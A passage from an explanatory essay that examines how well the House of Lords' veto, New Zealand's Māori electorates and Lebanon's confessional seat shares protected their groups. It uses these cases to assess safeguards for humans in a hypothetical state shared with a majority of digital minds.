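The table compares the methods assuming that, in every district, 30 per cent of humans support the same compliant candidate, the other 70 per cent support the same independent, and digital voters always support the compliant candidate.

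| Method | Compliant members out of thirty |
|---|---|
| All voters elect one member per district | 30 |
| Humans choose a panel of four, then all voters elect one | 30 |
| Humans alone elect one member per district | 0 |
| Humans alone vote, with seats in proportion to votes | 9 |
| Lottery among humans | 9 on average |

A lottery could produce a compliant majority of sixteen or more by bad luck, but the chance is only about 0.6 per cent. In a human chamber of three hundred, the chance of a compliant majority would be negligible.

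The larger risks come after the draw. Members without political experience would rely more on staff and AI assistants. They would not face re-election, so they might have less to lose by taking a bribe than a politician who hoped to keep the seat. Many people would also refuse to serve, and a digital party could pay independent-minded people to refuse. Compulsory service, as with juries, would prevent this, but some of the members holding a veto would then be very reluctant to serve.

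Whoever runs the draw must also be honest. Ireland recruited 99 citizens to an assembly that advised on abortion and other subjects from 2016 to 2018. Seven of the replacement members got their places through a recruiter's acquaintances instead of by random selection. That recruiter was careless and had no stake in the result. A digital majority that ran the computers holding the human register would have far more reason to interfere, which is another argument for having humans keep the register. Officials could also draw the names in public, with numbered balls.

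## How did elected majorities curb the hereditary House of Lords?

In 1830 the British House of Lords could reject any bill, and most of its members had inherited their seats. It lost its veto over nearly all bills in 1911, and the last members who sat by right of birth left in April 2026. The main steps were all lawful, and the Lords agreed to all but one. A human-only chamber with an absolute veto would start with the power the Lords once had, so it matters how much of the Lords' decline depended on heredity.

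### The threat of new peers

The monarch can create peers on the prime minister's advice, and no law limits how many. Queen Anne created twelve at once in 1712 to secure a majority for peace with France. In 1831 the Lords rejected a bill that would have given more men the vote and abolished dozens of Commons seats that patrons controlled. The Commons passed another version, but on 7 May 1832 the Lords voted by 151 to 116 to postpone the clauses abolishing seats.

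The prime minister, Earl Grey, then asked William IV for fifty or sixty new peers, according to the timeline on The Peel Web. The king refused, and Grey's government resigned. The Duke of Wellington, who opposed the bill, couldn't form a government, so on 18 May the king gave Grey full authority to create peers. According to UK Parliament's *Reform and the Birmingham connection*, the king also wrote to the peers, without Grey's knowledge, to warn them of the consequences of another rejection. Most opponents stayed away, the bill passed by 106 to 22, and the king never had to create the new peers.

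Wellington thought a bad bill was better than a serious risk of civil disturbance. *The Salisbury Doctrine* (Dymond and Deadman, 2006) quotes the historian Godfrey Le May on the wider argument that the Lords should save its veto for some greater occasion. But by giving way, the Lords also showed later governments how to get past its veto.

As more men got the vote, the Lords needed a democratic reason for rejecting bills. From 1868 the third Marquess of Salisbury, a future prime minister, argued that peers should yield to the nation but not to the Commons, so they could hold up an important bill until voters had judged it at an election. That year the Lords rejected a bill aimed at Ireland's established Protestant church. The Liberals won the next election largely on that issue, and in 1869 the Lords let a more drastic bill through. Salisbury wrote in an 1872 letter that the rule had the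 advantage of hardly limiting the peers' independence, because they would so rarely have to yield. A human chamber couldn't rely on this doctrine, because an electorate that was nine-tenths digital would usually side with the open house.

### The 1909 budget and the king's promise

In 1909 the Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a supertax on high incomes and new taxes on land. Many peers were large landowners. By long custom the Lords didn't reject budgets, but on 30 November it rejected this one on the grounds that voters should judge it first. The vote was 350 to 75, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *The Budget*.

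The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, called an election for January 1910. He lost his majority but stayed in office with the support of Labour and Irish Nationalist members. UK Parliament's *Constitutional crisis* explains that the Lords took the result as approval of the budget and passed it in April. By then the government wanted to abolish the Lords' veto. The Irish members were keen to help because the Lords had rejected home rule, or self-government for Ireland, in 1893.

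A bill to abolish the veto also had to pass the Lords, so Asquith turned to the method of 1832, the threat to create new peers. His account is in Hansard's *Creation of Peers*. On 15 November 1910 the Cabinet told George V that it couldn't advise a second election unless he was ready to create peers if the voters returned an adequate majority for its policy. The king agreed, and ministers kept the understanding secret for eight months. Asquith argued that resigning instead would have changed nothing, because the Commons would have refused money to a Conservative government, which couldn't have lasted a week.

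In the December election the Liberals and Conservatives won 272 seats each, and Asquith's allies kept him in power. The peers then tried to save part of their veto. In July 1911 they voted 253 to 46 to exempt bills affecting the Crown, devolution or any other issue of "great gravity", and to send those bills to a referendum. This would have worked much like a veto on listed subjects, but with the final decision left to voters. The Commons rejected the proposal.

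### 131 votes to 114

On 10 August the Lords had to decide whether to insist on its amendments. Lord Morley, speaking for the government, said the king would create enough peers to defeat any possible combination of the opposition parties (Hansard 1911), but he gave no number. According to Lexden's *The bishops and the rats*, Asquith had compiled a list of 249 candidates, while Dymond and Deadman report that the king had agreed to create as many as 500 peers.

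If the peers gave way, the bill would pass, but the Unionists (the Conservatives and their allies) would keep their majority in the Lords and a power to delay most bills for two years. If they resisted, the bill would probably still pass within weeks, and hundreds of new Liberal peers would then vote for home rule. Resistance made sense only if the threat to create peers was a bluff, as some of the "diehards" believed, or if honour mattered more than the outcome. The fourth Marquess of Salisbury suggested that the Conservatives could create peers of their own once they returned to power, but another Unionist replied that the party could hardly do so after just calling it an outrage.

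The Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114. About 300 Unionist peers abstained, but 37 others joined 81 Liberals and 13 bishops in voting with the government. If those 37 had abstained too, the government would have lost by 114 to 94.

Before 1911, no law could change the Lords' powers without the Lords' consent. A chamber reserved for humans might have the same protection, but the Lords consented in 1911 because the government could lawfully threaten to have enough new peers created to outvote them.

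### What the Parliament Acts changed

The *Parliament Act 1911* (1911) replaced the general veto with a power to delay, and the *Parliament Act 1949* (1949) shortened the delay.

| Kind of bill | Lords' power before 1911 | Under the 1911 Act | Since 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bills | Absolute veto | One month's delay | One month's delay |
| Most other public bills from the Commons | Absolute veto | Delay until the Commons has passed the bill in three successive sessions, over at least two years | Delay until the Commons has passed the bill in two successive sessions, over at least one year |
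| Bills to prolong a parliament beyond five years | Absolute veto | Absolute veto | Absolute veto |

The one-year delay for ordinary bills runs from the second reading in the Commons, which is the first vote on a bill's principle, rather than from the Lords' rejection. Suppose the Commons holds that vote on 1 March and the Lords rejects the bill on 1 July. The Commons can pass the same bill again the following March, in a new session, and it becomes law even if the Lords rejects it a second time. The July rejection therefore delays the bill by eight or nine months.

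A money bill deals only with taxation, public spending, government borrowing and closely related matters. The Speaker of the Commons decides which bills qualify, and no court can question the decision. The Lords normally passes such bills in time, and *Money bills*, the British government's guidance, notes that none has yet become law without the Lords' consent. If a shared state copied this rule, the food tax in the earlier example would be a money bill, and an officer of the open house would decide whether the human chamber could delay it for a year or only a month.

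The Lords kept its veto over prolonging a parliament because a majority that could postpone elections could stay in power indefinitely. The 1911 Act also cut the maximum life of a parliament from seven years to five. In both world wars, Parliament extended its term beyond five years with the Lords' agreement.

### Using the 1911 Act to amend itself

In 1947 the Labour government feared that the Lords would block its plan to nationalise the steel industry, so it introduced a bill to halve the two years for which they could delay legislation. The parties' leaders met the next year to look for a compromise. *The Parliament Act 1949* (House of Lords Library, 2005) reports that they came close. The Conservatives wanted at least twelve months from a bill's final vote in the Commons, and Labour offered nine, or a year from the second reading if that was longer. After the talks failed, the Lords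 rejected the bill three times. It became the only one of the main reforms to pass without their agreement when it was enacted under the 1911 Act in December 1949.

Opponents of a ban on hunting with dogs challenged that procedure in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). The Hunting Act 2004 had become law without the Lords' consent under the shorter timetable, so if the 1949 Act was invalid, the ban was too. The challengers argued that Parliament in 1911 had delegated a power to the monarch and the Commons, and that nobody can use a delegated power to enlarge it. Several eminent constitutional lawyers had made the same argument for decades.

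Nine judges heard the final appeal and unanimously rejected it. Lord Bingham reasoned that the 1911 Act had restricted the Lords and so created a second way to make an ordinary Act of Parliament, rather than delegating power. The procedure covered "any" public bill apart from the stated exceptions, which didn't include bills to amend the 1911 Act. A lower court had suggested that the procedure could make modest constitutional changes but not fundamental ones. The judges found nothing in the Act to support that distinction.

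The judges were divided on whether the Commons could use the procedure to delete the exception for prolonging a parliament, then use it again to postpone an election. Lord Bingham thought it could, but Lords Nicholls, Hope and Carswell disagreed because the exception would then be useless. Lord Steyn was troubled that the government's argument would also let the Commons abolish the Lords, and he left open whether judges would accept that.

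Lord Donaldson, a retired judge, had proposed a bill in 2000 to remedy this. It would have confirmed the 1949 Act but barred any further use of the procedure to change the Lords' powers or membership, or to amend the procedure itself. The bill didn't become law. A constitution that let a human chamber only delay bills would need a similar clause from the start. Otherwise, the open house could cut the delay from a year to a week.

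### The Salisbury convention

After winning the 1945 election, Labour had a large majority in the Commons but very few supporters in the Lords. Viscount Cranborne, who led the Conservative peers and later became the fifth Marquess of Salisbury, reached an understanding with Viscount Addison, Labour's leader in the Lords. Cranborne said it would be constitutionally wrong to oppose proposals that the government had put to voters at an election. His grandfather, the third marquess, had used the same idea of an electoral mandate to justify rejecting bills.

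Under the modern convention, as described in King's College London's *The Salisbury Addison Convention*, the Lords gives a second reading to a bill promised in the governing party's manifesto, doesn't wreck it with amendments, and returns it to the Commons in reasonable time. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* (2017) adds that the Lords doesn't normally block any government bill, whether or not it was in a manifesto.

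No court enforces this convention. Peers observe it largely because they are unelected, and members of an elected human chamber would have less reason to. If those members had promised human voters that they would block a cut in payments, they would have a mandate too, although the digital parties could point to nine times as many votes.

### The last hereditary members

Governments have been able to appoint large numbers of peers for life since 1958, so the chamber gradually depended less on inheritance. In 1999 Tony Blair's Labour government removed 667 hereditary peers, according to Politics.co.uk's *House of Lords Act 1999* (2026). It let 92 stay, supposedly for a short time, to avoid a rebellion in the Lords. By-elections among hereditary peers filled most of the vacancies that followed, and the exception lasted more than 26 years.

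The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended the right to sit in the Lords by virtue of a hereditary title. It received royal assent on 18 March and removed the remaining hereditary members when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April, though they kept their titles. The Act also removed the Lords' power to judge disputed claims to hereditary titles. The House now consists of life peers and Church of England bishops (obiterj, 2026, *Peerages and Membership of the House of Lords*).

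The bill reached the Lords in November 2024 and took another sixteen months to become law. Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving* reports that the peers' resistance produced a compromise under which an undisclosed number of hereditary members could return as life peers.

The preamble to the 1911 Act promised a second chamber on a "popular instead of hereditary basis". The hereditary seats have gone, but voters still don't elect any members. The prime minister can still add to the chamber, and *Political Peerages July 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced new members.

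### Houses that voted for their own abolition

In two other parliaments, governments added members to an upper house so that it would vote to abolish itself. In Queensland, the governor appointed members of the Legislative Council for life on ministers' advice. The Council repeatedly blocked bills from the Labor government elected in 1915, including bills to abolish the Council. Labor put abolition to a referendum in 1917 and lost by about three to two. In 1920 the acting governor, a former Labor Speaker, appointed fourteen new Labor members. The Council voted for its own abolition in October 1921, and the law took effect in March 1922.

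New Zealand's government also appointed the members of its Legislative Council. By 1950 the Council seldom resisted the lower house, and many politicians thought it useless. The prime minister, Sidney Holland, appointed 25 members whom people called the "suicide squad", and their votes helped abolish the Council from the start of 1951. A parliamentary committee later proposed a new senate, but no government created one.

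Neither council was hereditary, so a house need not be hereditary to be easy to pack. Queensland's case is more worrying because its voters had wanted to keep their council. Packing can fail, as it did in New South Wales when some of the new members refused to vote for abolition, but a guarantee shouldn't depend on appointees defying the government that chose them.

### What a weakened house can still do

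After the Lords lost their veto, they could still delay a bill long enough for circumstances to change. The Commons first passed the Irish Home Rule Bill in January 1913, but the Lords kept rejecting it, so it couldn't become law until 1914. By the time it received royal assent that September, the First World War had begun, so Parliament suspended it, and it never took effect.

A more recent case is closer to the dispute over payments to humans. In October 2015 the Lords voted to delay regulations that would have cut tax credits, a benefit for people on low wages. The Parliament Acts don't cover such regulations, so the government couldn't use them to override the vote. The chancellor, George Osborne, dropped the cuts a month later. He was also under pressure from his own party, whose members worried about the next election, but digital parties would have less to fear from angry human voters.

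Governments usually bargain with the Lords rather than wait to override it. Only seven Acts have become law without its consent since 1911, according to UK Parliament. The Lords also improves bills it doesn't want to stop. Horne (2026), a former legal adviser to its committees, argues in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* that it examines legislation more carefully than the Commons, whose members have less time and freedom because of constituency work and party discipline. Partly for that reason, he opposes the Labour politician Andy Burnham's proposals for wholesale reform. Digital legislators might be less overworked, but they could still miss how a bill would affect humans, who need to eat and sleep.

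### Which causes would apply to a human chamber?

The power to add members is the easiest of the causes to remove. If the constitution fixes the number of seats and only humans elect the members, no minister can create a majority by appointing supporters. The open house could come closest to this by redefining "human" by ordinary law to admit uploads to the human electorate.

Heredity contributed much more to the Lords' loss of legitimacy. During the debate of August 1911, the former prime minister Lord Rosebery called an unreformed, hereditary House "wholly unfitted to resist great popular movements." The Unionists had proposed replacing it with a chamber of 350 members. MPs would choose 120 of them, and the parties would share another 100 seats in proportion to their strength in the Commons. Lexden writes that Asquith refused because he wanted only to subordinate the Lords to the Commons.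 A House with a better claim to represent the public would have been harder to override.

Critics objected not only to heredity but also to how the peers, a small group, defended their own land from taxation and used the veto selectively. In 1906 the peers wrecked a Liberal education bill but passed a bill on trade unions that they also disliked, because they didn't want to fight organised labour. An elected human chamber could lose respect in the same way if it blocked taxes on human property or regularly helped one digital party against another.

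Control of taxation would matter just as much in a chamber without hereditary members. A government can't run a state without an annual budget, so a digital majority would probably refuse to give humans a veto over it. The majority might accept a list of protected subjects that left the budget to the open house but covered taxes on food and cuts in payments to humans.

The peers gave way partly because their seats were inherited, but also because defeat would still leave most of them with their titles, their estates and a place in a House that could delay bills. Humans who depended on state payments would have more at stake and might hold out longer, unless the majority could stop the payments during the dispute. In 1832 and 1911 the government's threat to create new peers was credible because the king could lawfully do so. If nobody in a shared state had the legal power to add human members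 to the reserved chamber, suspend it or cut off its funds, the digital majority would have to break the law to carry out a comparable threat.

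## What have the Māori electorates secured?

New Zealand's Māori electorates are seats in Parliament filled by voters on a separate Māori roll. They have lasted since 1867 even though a simple majority could abolish them, whereas the House of Lords lost a veto that had once seemed permanent. The seats have given Māori a continuous presence in Parliament, but influence over laws mainly when other parties needed the votes of the MPs who held them.

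### Four seats for five years

In the 1860s a man in New Zealand usually needed property in his own name to vote, and Māori tribes held most of their land in common. The *Maori Representation Act 1867* gave this as the main reason for creating four electorates in which Māori men aged 21 and over would elect Māori members. The Act called the seats a "temporary provision" and was due to expire after five years. Legislators expected a new land court to have turned most tribal land into individual titles by then, so that Māori men could join the ordinary rolls. That took much longer. Parliament extended the Act in 1872 and removed the time limit in 1876.

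Settler politicians also had less generous motives. Some wanted to reward tribes that had fought on the government's side in the wars of that decade. Others preferred four Māori members to large numbers of Māori voters in settler electorates. About 50,000 Māori shared the four seats, or one for every 12,500 people, while about 250,000 settlers had 72, or one for every 3,500. A proportional share for Māori would have been about a dozen seats.

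| Year | Māori share of the population | Māori seats | Share of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 17% | 4 of 76 | 5% |
| 1896 | 6% | 4 of 74 | 5% |
| 1986 | 12% | 4 of 95 | 4% |

The four Māori seats came close to matching the Māori share of the population only in the 1890s, after disease and land loss had reduced the Māori population to about 42,000 and immigration had multiplied the number of settlers. The Māori population then recovered, but the number of seats didn't change.

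The guarantee also limited Māori representation. Until 1967 the law barred most Māori from standing in any other electorate, and until 1975 people of more than half Māori descent had to enrol on the Māori roll. Population growth therefore added people to the four Māori electorates without adding seats. In 1975 a Labour government passed a law tying the number of seats to the Māori population, but a National government restored the fixed four the next year, before the change had taken effect. A guarantee for humans would avoid this problem if it set a minimum number of seats and let humans stand for the others too.

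### The advice to drop them

In 1986 a Royal Commission recommended that New Zealand adopt mixed-member proportional voting, or MMP. Under MMP each voter has one vote for a local member and another for a party, and the party votes decide each party's total number of seats. The Commission advised dropping the Māori seats if Parliament adopted MMP. Labour had won all four at almost every election since 1943, so neither large party had much reason to compete for Māori votes. With proportional voting and a common roll, a Māori vote anywhere in the country would be worth as much to a party as any other. The Commission also proposed exempting parties that mainly represented Māori interests from the minimum share of the vote needed to enter Parliament.

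The legal scholar Jones (2026) points out in *The Māori seats aren't the problem with MMP* that the Commission still saw value in a separate roll, because it made Māori members answerable to Māori voters. The Commission also thought that Māori and the Crown should together settle the constitutional position of Māori. Māori organisations objected strongly to losing the seats, and the Electoral Act 1993, which introduced MMP, kept them but ended their fixed number.

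### How the number is calculated

Voters who declare Māori descent choose between the Māori roll and the general roll. They could once switch only during a few months after each census, but a 2022 law lets them switch at almost any time. Everyone has the same party vote, so the choice of roll affects only which local member they help to elect.

Officials then estimate the Māori electoral population, M, which includes children. If D is the number of people of Māori descent, m the number of voters on the Māori roll and g the number of voters of Māori descent on the general roll,

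M = D × m / (m + g)

Officials set the number of Māori electorates by dividing the Māori electoral population by the average population of a South Island general electorate and rounding to the nearest whole number. The law gives the South Island 16 general electorates, so that average is the island's general electoral population divided by 16, according to a statement by the government statistician (Scoop, 2007).

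The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026) reports that the quota per seat (q) was 70,037 people at the 2025 review and that the average Māori electorate had 74,367. The seven electorates therefore had a total Māori electoral population (M) of about 520,600. Dividing M by q gives 7.43, which rounds to seven seats. About 4,700 more people would have raised the number to eight.

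The formula gave Māori five seats in 1996, six in 1999 and seven from 2002. By April 2026 the Māori roll had more than 305,000 voters, and more than 257,000 voters of Māori descent were on the general roll. The Spinoff calculates from those figures that Māori should already have at least eight seats. They would have about 16 if everyone eligible chose the Māori roll.

However, the number of Māori seats changes only when officials review the electorates. In 2026 the government introduced a bill that would postpone the next review to 2032 and keep the number at seven until then. Te Pāti Māori, the largest party in the Māori electorates, expects Māori to qualify for nine or ten seats by then. A majority can therefore limit the seats without repealing anything, much as one did in 1976.

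Māori and general electorates have roughly equal populations, so the formula is easier to defend than a fixed share against the objection that votes should be equal. It also lets members of the group show how much they want separate seats, since the number falls if most of them prefer the general roll. But it wouldn't protect humans from losing seats as digital minds copied themselves. If the hundred-seat country fixed the number of digital electorates at 90, as New Zealand fixes the South Island's at 16, and gave human electorates the same population per seat, humans would start with ten seats and lose half of them when the digital population doubled. The New Zealand formula suits a minority that is growing relative to everyone else, while humans would need a fixed share of seats.

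### Attempts to abolish them

The Electoral Act protects six rules, including the voting age, the three-year parliamentary term and the method of voting. Changing one of them takes three quarters of MPs or a majority in a referendum, according to the public broadcaster RNZ. The section that creates the Māori electorates isn't protected. Part of the 2022 law on switching rolls needed 90 votes out of 120 because it amended a protected section, while abolishing the seats altogether would have needed only 61.

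Labour's Rino Tirikatene introduced a bill to protect the Māori seats in 2018, but it never became law. The Green Party announced another in January 2026.

Opponents have also failed to abolish the seats, usually because they lacked votes or needed an ally. National promised to abolish them under Don Brash but narrowly lost the 2005 election. In 2008 National, now led by John Key, planned to remove the seats once the state had settled historical claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. After winning the election, Key signed a support agreement with the Māori Party, now Te Pāti Māori. National promised not to remove the seats without the consent of the Māori people, and the Māori Party put aside its demand to entrench them. New Zealand First campaigned for a binding referendum in 2017. It then joined a government led by Labour, which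 had just won all seven Māori seats, and their agreement didn't include the referendum.

After the 2023 election, the libertarian ACT party introduced the Treaty Principles Bill, which would have redefined the principles that courts and officials derive from the Treaty. It didn't mention the electorates, but many Māori saw it as an attack on the idea that they have any distinct constitutional status. Tens of thousands of people marched on Parliament in November 2024, and in April 2025 MPs rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11. The march may not have decided the result, because National and New Zealand First had agreed to support the bill only through its early stages.

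Reserved seats in local government, called Māori wards, did less well. The same government required most councils that had created wards without a public vote to hold a vote or drop the wards. In October 2025, 42 councils held binding polls, and voters in more than half of them chose to abolish their wards from 2028. All local voters could take part, and in most of these places the great majority of voters weren't Māori. Local polls have low turnout and don't predict a national vote exactly, but these results suggest the Māori electorates are safer with party leaders who need allies than they would be in a referendum.

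### One vote short

In the general election of 7 November 2026, National, ACT and New Zealand First together won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to Graham-McLay (2026), in *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a new centrist party*. New Zealand First had again campaigned for a referendum on abolishing the Māori seats. On 24 November ACT's leader, David Seymour, said his party might demand one in coalition talks. Oliver (2026), in *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*, reports that Seymour suggested holding it in November 2027, so that the result would apply at the 2029 election.

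Seymour blamed the Māori seats for an "overhang", which occurs when a party wins more electorates than its party vote entitles it to. The party keeps the extra seats, and Parliament grows beyond its usual 120. Te Pāti Māori had asked supporters to give their party vote to other parties on the left, and it won five Māori electorates with a party vote worth only one seat. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, counts four overhang seats for Te Pāti Māori and six for National.

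Without Te Pāti Māori's four extra seats, the three right-wing parties would have had a majority. If Labour had won those four electorates instead, those seats would have counted towards its proportional share. Parliament would have had 126 seats, and 65 would have been enough to govern.

Abolishing the Māori electorates wouldn't necessarily have helped the right, though. The pollster Farrar (2026), in *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, used provisional results to estimate that National would probably have lost nine general electorates, and perhaps four more, if people on the Māori roll had voted in them. National's overhang would then have disappeared as well, and with no overhang seats the three parties would have had about 59 of 120 seats, still short of a majority. The political scientist Lara Greaves called abolition potentially "quite a silly move"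 for the right because about 90 per cent of party votes in the Māori electorates go to the left, according to News Wire's *ACT may push for a referendum on scrapping New Zealand’s Māori seats* (2026).

The decision may now rest with Opportunity, a new centrist party with seven seats. *What Māori policy will be on the table in coalition negotiations?* (Rātana, 2026) reports that the party opposes scrapping the Māori seats but may or may not accept a referendum. National's leader, Christopher Luxon, has said the seats don't make much sense. A referendum isn't a priority for his party, but he hasn't ruled one out. At the end of November, Oliver thought a new government was unlikely before the new year (*Kingmaker or spoiler?*, 2026).

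### What the seats have delivered

At least four Māori have sat in every parliament since the first Māori elections in 1868. *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026) reports a preliminary count of 36 MPs of Māori descent for 2026, about 27 per cent of all MPs and well above the Māori share of the population. No more than seven of them represent Māori electorates, so at least 29 came from general electorates and party lists. The Royal Commission was therefore largely right that proportional voting would bring Māori into Parliament by other routes. But those MPs owe their places to party leaders or to mostly non-Māori voters, which matters most when a party's policy conflicts with Māori interests.

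The seats gave Māori little protection when nobody needed their votes. Māori owned about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about 9 per cent in 1939. Much of the land passed to settlers and the state under laws that four Māori members couldn't block.

The four Māori members had far more influence when the other members were closely divided. In 1946 Labour won 42 seats and National 38. All four Māori members belonged to Labour, so its government depended on them. It depended on them again in 1957, when Labour won by 41 to 39. But the four members were loyal to Labour, and a party has less reason to make concessions to a group whose votes it can count on.

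The separate Māori Party bargained more openly after it won five of the seven electorates in 2008. National could form a majority with either the Māori Party or ACT, but the Māori Party still got ministerial posts, a family welfare programme called Whānau Ora, and the repeal of a 2004 law that had stopped Māori from asking the courts to recognise their ownership of the foreshore and seabed. The replacement law, passed in 2011, let tribes seek customary title to parts of the coast under strict conditions. In 2025 a different majority tightened those conditions, which shows that a minority can lose what it won by bargaining when the majority changes.

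Evidence on turnout is mixed. *Minority Representation, Empowerment, and Participation* (2004), by Susan Banducci, Todd Donovan and Jeffrey Karp, used New Zealand survey data to link having a Māori representative to higher turnout and a more favourable view of how government responds to people. But Māori voters choose which roll to join, and those on the Māori roll may already be more politically active. Māori turnout has also been below the national average for decades, despite the seats.

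Tahana (2026) reports in *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders* that turnout in the Māori electorates rose to 72.9 per cent in 2026, the highest since 1996, while national turnout fell to a record low. Tukaki (2026) reports in *#election2026* that almost 15,000 more voters had joined the Māori roll between 2023 and the election. Anger at the government probably explains much of both increases, but the separate roll gave angry voters a way to increase their group's future number of seats as well as vote against the government.

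### Could humans count on the same protection?

The Māori electorates have survived partly because their seven members, who have no veto, seldom stop a government from doing what it wants. A party that abolished the electorates, however, could lose a coalition partner, face huge street protests and send hundreds of thousands of mostly left-wing voters into marginal general electorates.

Humans might have some of these advantages at first, while they were numerous enough to decide close contests between digital parties. At a thousand digital voters to one human, they would almost never do so. The human share of voters would fall over time, whereas the Māori share should rise, because Māori make up a third of New Zealanders under 25.

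Protest might also be less effective against digital minds. New Zealand's politicians live among Māori, have Māori relatives and colleagues, and depend on an economy in which Māori work, pay taxes and own businesses. Tribal leaders also have influence outside Parliament. *Iwi leaders think Winston Peters should go left. Who thinks they’re right?* (Rātana, 2026) describes them urging Labour and New Zealand First to open talks on forming a government. If digital minds no longer needed human workers or consumers, a march or a strike would do them little harm. They would also have more to gain from abolition, because thirty human seats, or a human chamber with a veto, would obstruct them more often than seven Māori members obstruct a New Zealand government.

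Māori also rely on a moral argument. Te Pāti Māori holds that the seats help the Crown to honour the Treaty, and that abolishing them would leave the Crown without authority to govern. Humans could similarly appeal to the terms on which digital minds got the vote, but this would persuade only digital citizens who felt bound by an agreement made before many of them existed.

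## What happened in Lebanon when seat shares stayed fixed and the population changed?

Christians are about a third of Lebanon's citizens but hold half the seats in its parliament. Since independence in 1943, Lebanon has changed the balance between Christian and Muslim seats only once, after a civil war that killed perhaps 150,000 people. In New Zealand, by contrast, the number of Māori seats can rise with the Māori electoral roll.

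### Counting the absent

France took control of Lebanon after the First World War and in 1920 added mostly Muslim towns and farmland to it. Christians had made up at least two thirds of the old Ottoman province, but they were only about half of the new state. The constitution of 1926 shared power among religious communities in proportion to their size, so a change in how officials counted people could now change how many seats each community held.

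Muslim leaders pressed for a new census in the hope of a larger share. The government held one in 1932, and it remains the last. *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin, 2009) shows how much the result depended on emigrants. Officials recorded 793,000 residents and about 255,000 emigrants, 85 per cent of whom were Christian. Christian leaders wanted to count the emigrants as full citizens, while Muslim leaders pointed out that most of them paid no taxes.

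The last column of the table applies the ratio that Lebanon later adopted, six Christian seats to five Muslim ones. The Druze count as Muslims.

| Who counts in 1932 | Christians | Muslims | Seats per Christian (seats per Muslim = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 48.7% | 1.17 |
| Residents and recent emigrants (the government's figures) | 53.3% | 45.5% | 1.02 |
| Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% | 0.83 |

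The same seat ratio gave a Christian 17 per cent more representation than a Muslim or 17 per cent less, depending on how the population was defined. A state shared with digital minds could have a similar argument about whether to count copies that were paused or running on foreign servers.

The six-to-five ratio of Christian to Muslim seats was negotiated in 1943. The acting head of state, Ayoub Tabet, counted all the emigrants who had claimed Lebanese nationality and gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. Egypt's prime minister and the French general Georges Catroux then agreed on 29 and 24. The British representative, Edward Spears, suggested 30 and 25 until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. Bechara al-Khoury, who became president that September, kept postponing the census, and the temporary ratio stayed in place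 for 46 years.

Khoury, a Christian, had also reached an unwritten agreement with the Sunni leader Riad al-Solh, later called the National Pact. Under it, Christians would give up French protection and Muslims would give up union with Syria. By convention, the president is a Maronite (a member of Lebanon's largest church), the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia.

### How the ratio became a grievance

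An unofficial count in 1956 still put Christians at about 54 per cent of the population and Muslims at 44, according to Fanack's *Population of Lebanon*. But Muslim families were larger, and Christians were more likely to emigrate. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) estimates that the Muslim population grew by 785 per cent between 1932 and 2018, and the Christian population by 174.5 per cent. At those rates, the Muslim population doubled about every 27 years and the Christian population about every 59.

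By the early 1970s many Lebanese believed that Muslims were the majority, but parliament had 54 Christian members and 45 Muslim ones. The presidency caused more resentment than the Christians' nine extra seats, because a Maronite president could appoint and dismiss the Sunni prime minister. Muslim politicians asked for equal shares and a weaker president. Many Christian leaders feared that one concession would lead to more.

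War broke out in April 1975. Arab News' *Taif's peace pact for Lebanon* attributes it partly to seat shares that had stayed the same while the population changed. There were also more immediate causes. Palestinian armed groups had moved to Lebanon after losing a war in Jordan, and they attacked Israel from Lebanese soil. Israel struck back. Many Muslims supported the Palestinians, but the main Christian parties regarded them as a foreign army and built up militias. Inequality added to the anger, since Beirut had grown rich on banking and trade while the mainly Shia south lacked roads, schools and hospitals. Syria sent in troops in 1976, and Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982.

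The course of the war counts against treating the ratio as its main cause. In February 1976, less than a year into the fighting, President Suleiman Frangieh, with Syria's support, offered Muslims equal seats. But Kamal Jumblatt, who led an alliance of left-wing and Muslim parties, wanted to abolish allocation by sect, and the war went on for another fourteen years. Some of the worst battles towards the end were between rival Christian forces or rival Shia ones. Still, three decades of refusal had given the government's opponents good reason to doubt that they could change the constitution peacefully.

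### Equal shares at Taif

In October 1989, 62 members of parliament met in the Saudi town of Taif to negotiate an end to the war. Voters had elected them in 1972, and no election had been possible since. The *Taif Accord*, as reproduced by Peace Accords Matrix, divides the seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and then proportionately among the sects on each side.

The Taif Agreement enlarged parliament from 99 seats to 108 by adding nine Muslim seats and taking none from Christians. A 1992 law raised the total to 128. Over the two expansions, Maronites went from 30 seats to 34, Sunnis from 20 to 27 and Shia from 19 to 27. As in India's 2026 plan, enlarging the house meant that no group had to lose seats.

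Christians lost more through the presidency. *The Taif Accords* describes a transfer of power from the president to a cabinet divided equally between Muslims and Christians. The president may chair cabinet meetings but can't vote. He must consult members of parliament before naming a prime minister, and must follow the result. He can ask ministers to reconsider a cabinet decision, but they can uphold it. Major decisions, including those on war, the budget and the electoral law, need the approval of two thirds of ministers when the cabinet can't reach consensus, so any group with more than a third of the cabinet can block them.

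The Taif Agreement also promised to end allocation by sect. Equal shares were to last only until parliament passed an electoral law without sectarian restrictions, and a national council headed by the president would plan the change. After the first non-sectarian election, a new senate would represent the religious communities, with powers limited to "crucial issues". This arrangement resembles the design that pairs an open house with a human chamber holding a veto on listed subjects.

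Lebanon has never tried the Taif Agreement's plan for a parliament elected without religious quotas. The agreement set no deadline, and the members who would have to pass the new electoral law owe their seats to the old one. In 1997 the government did remove religion from identity cards, as the agreement required, but it reportedly kept the information in a central data bank.

### No census since 1932

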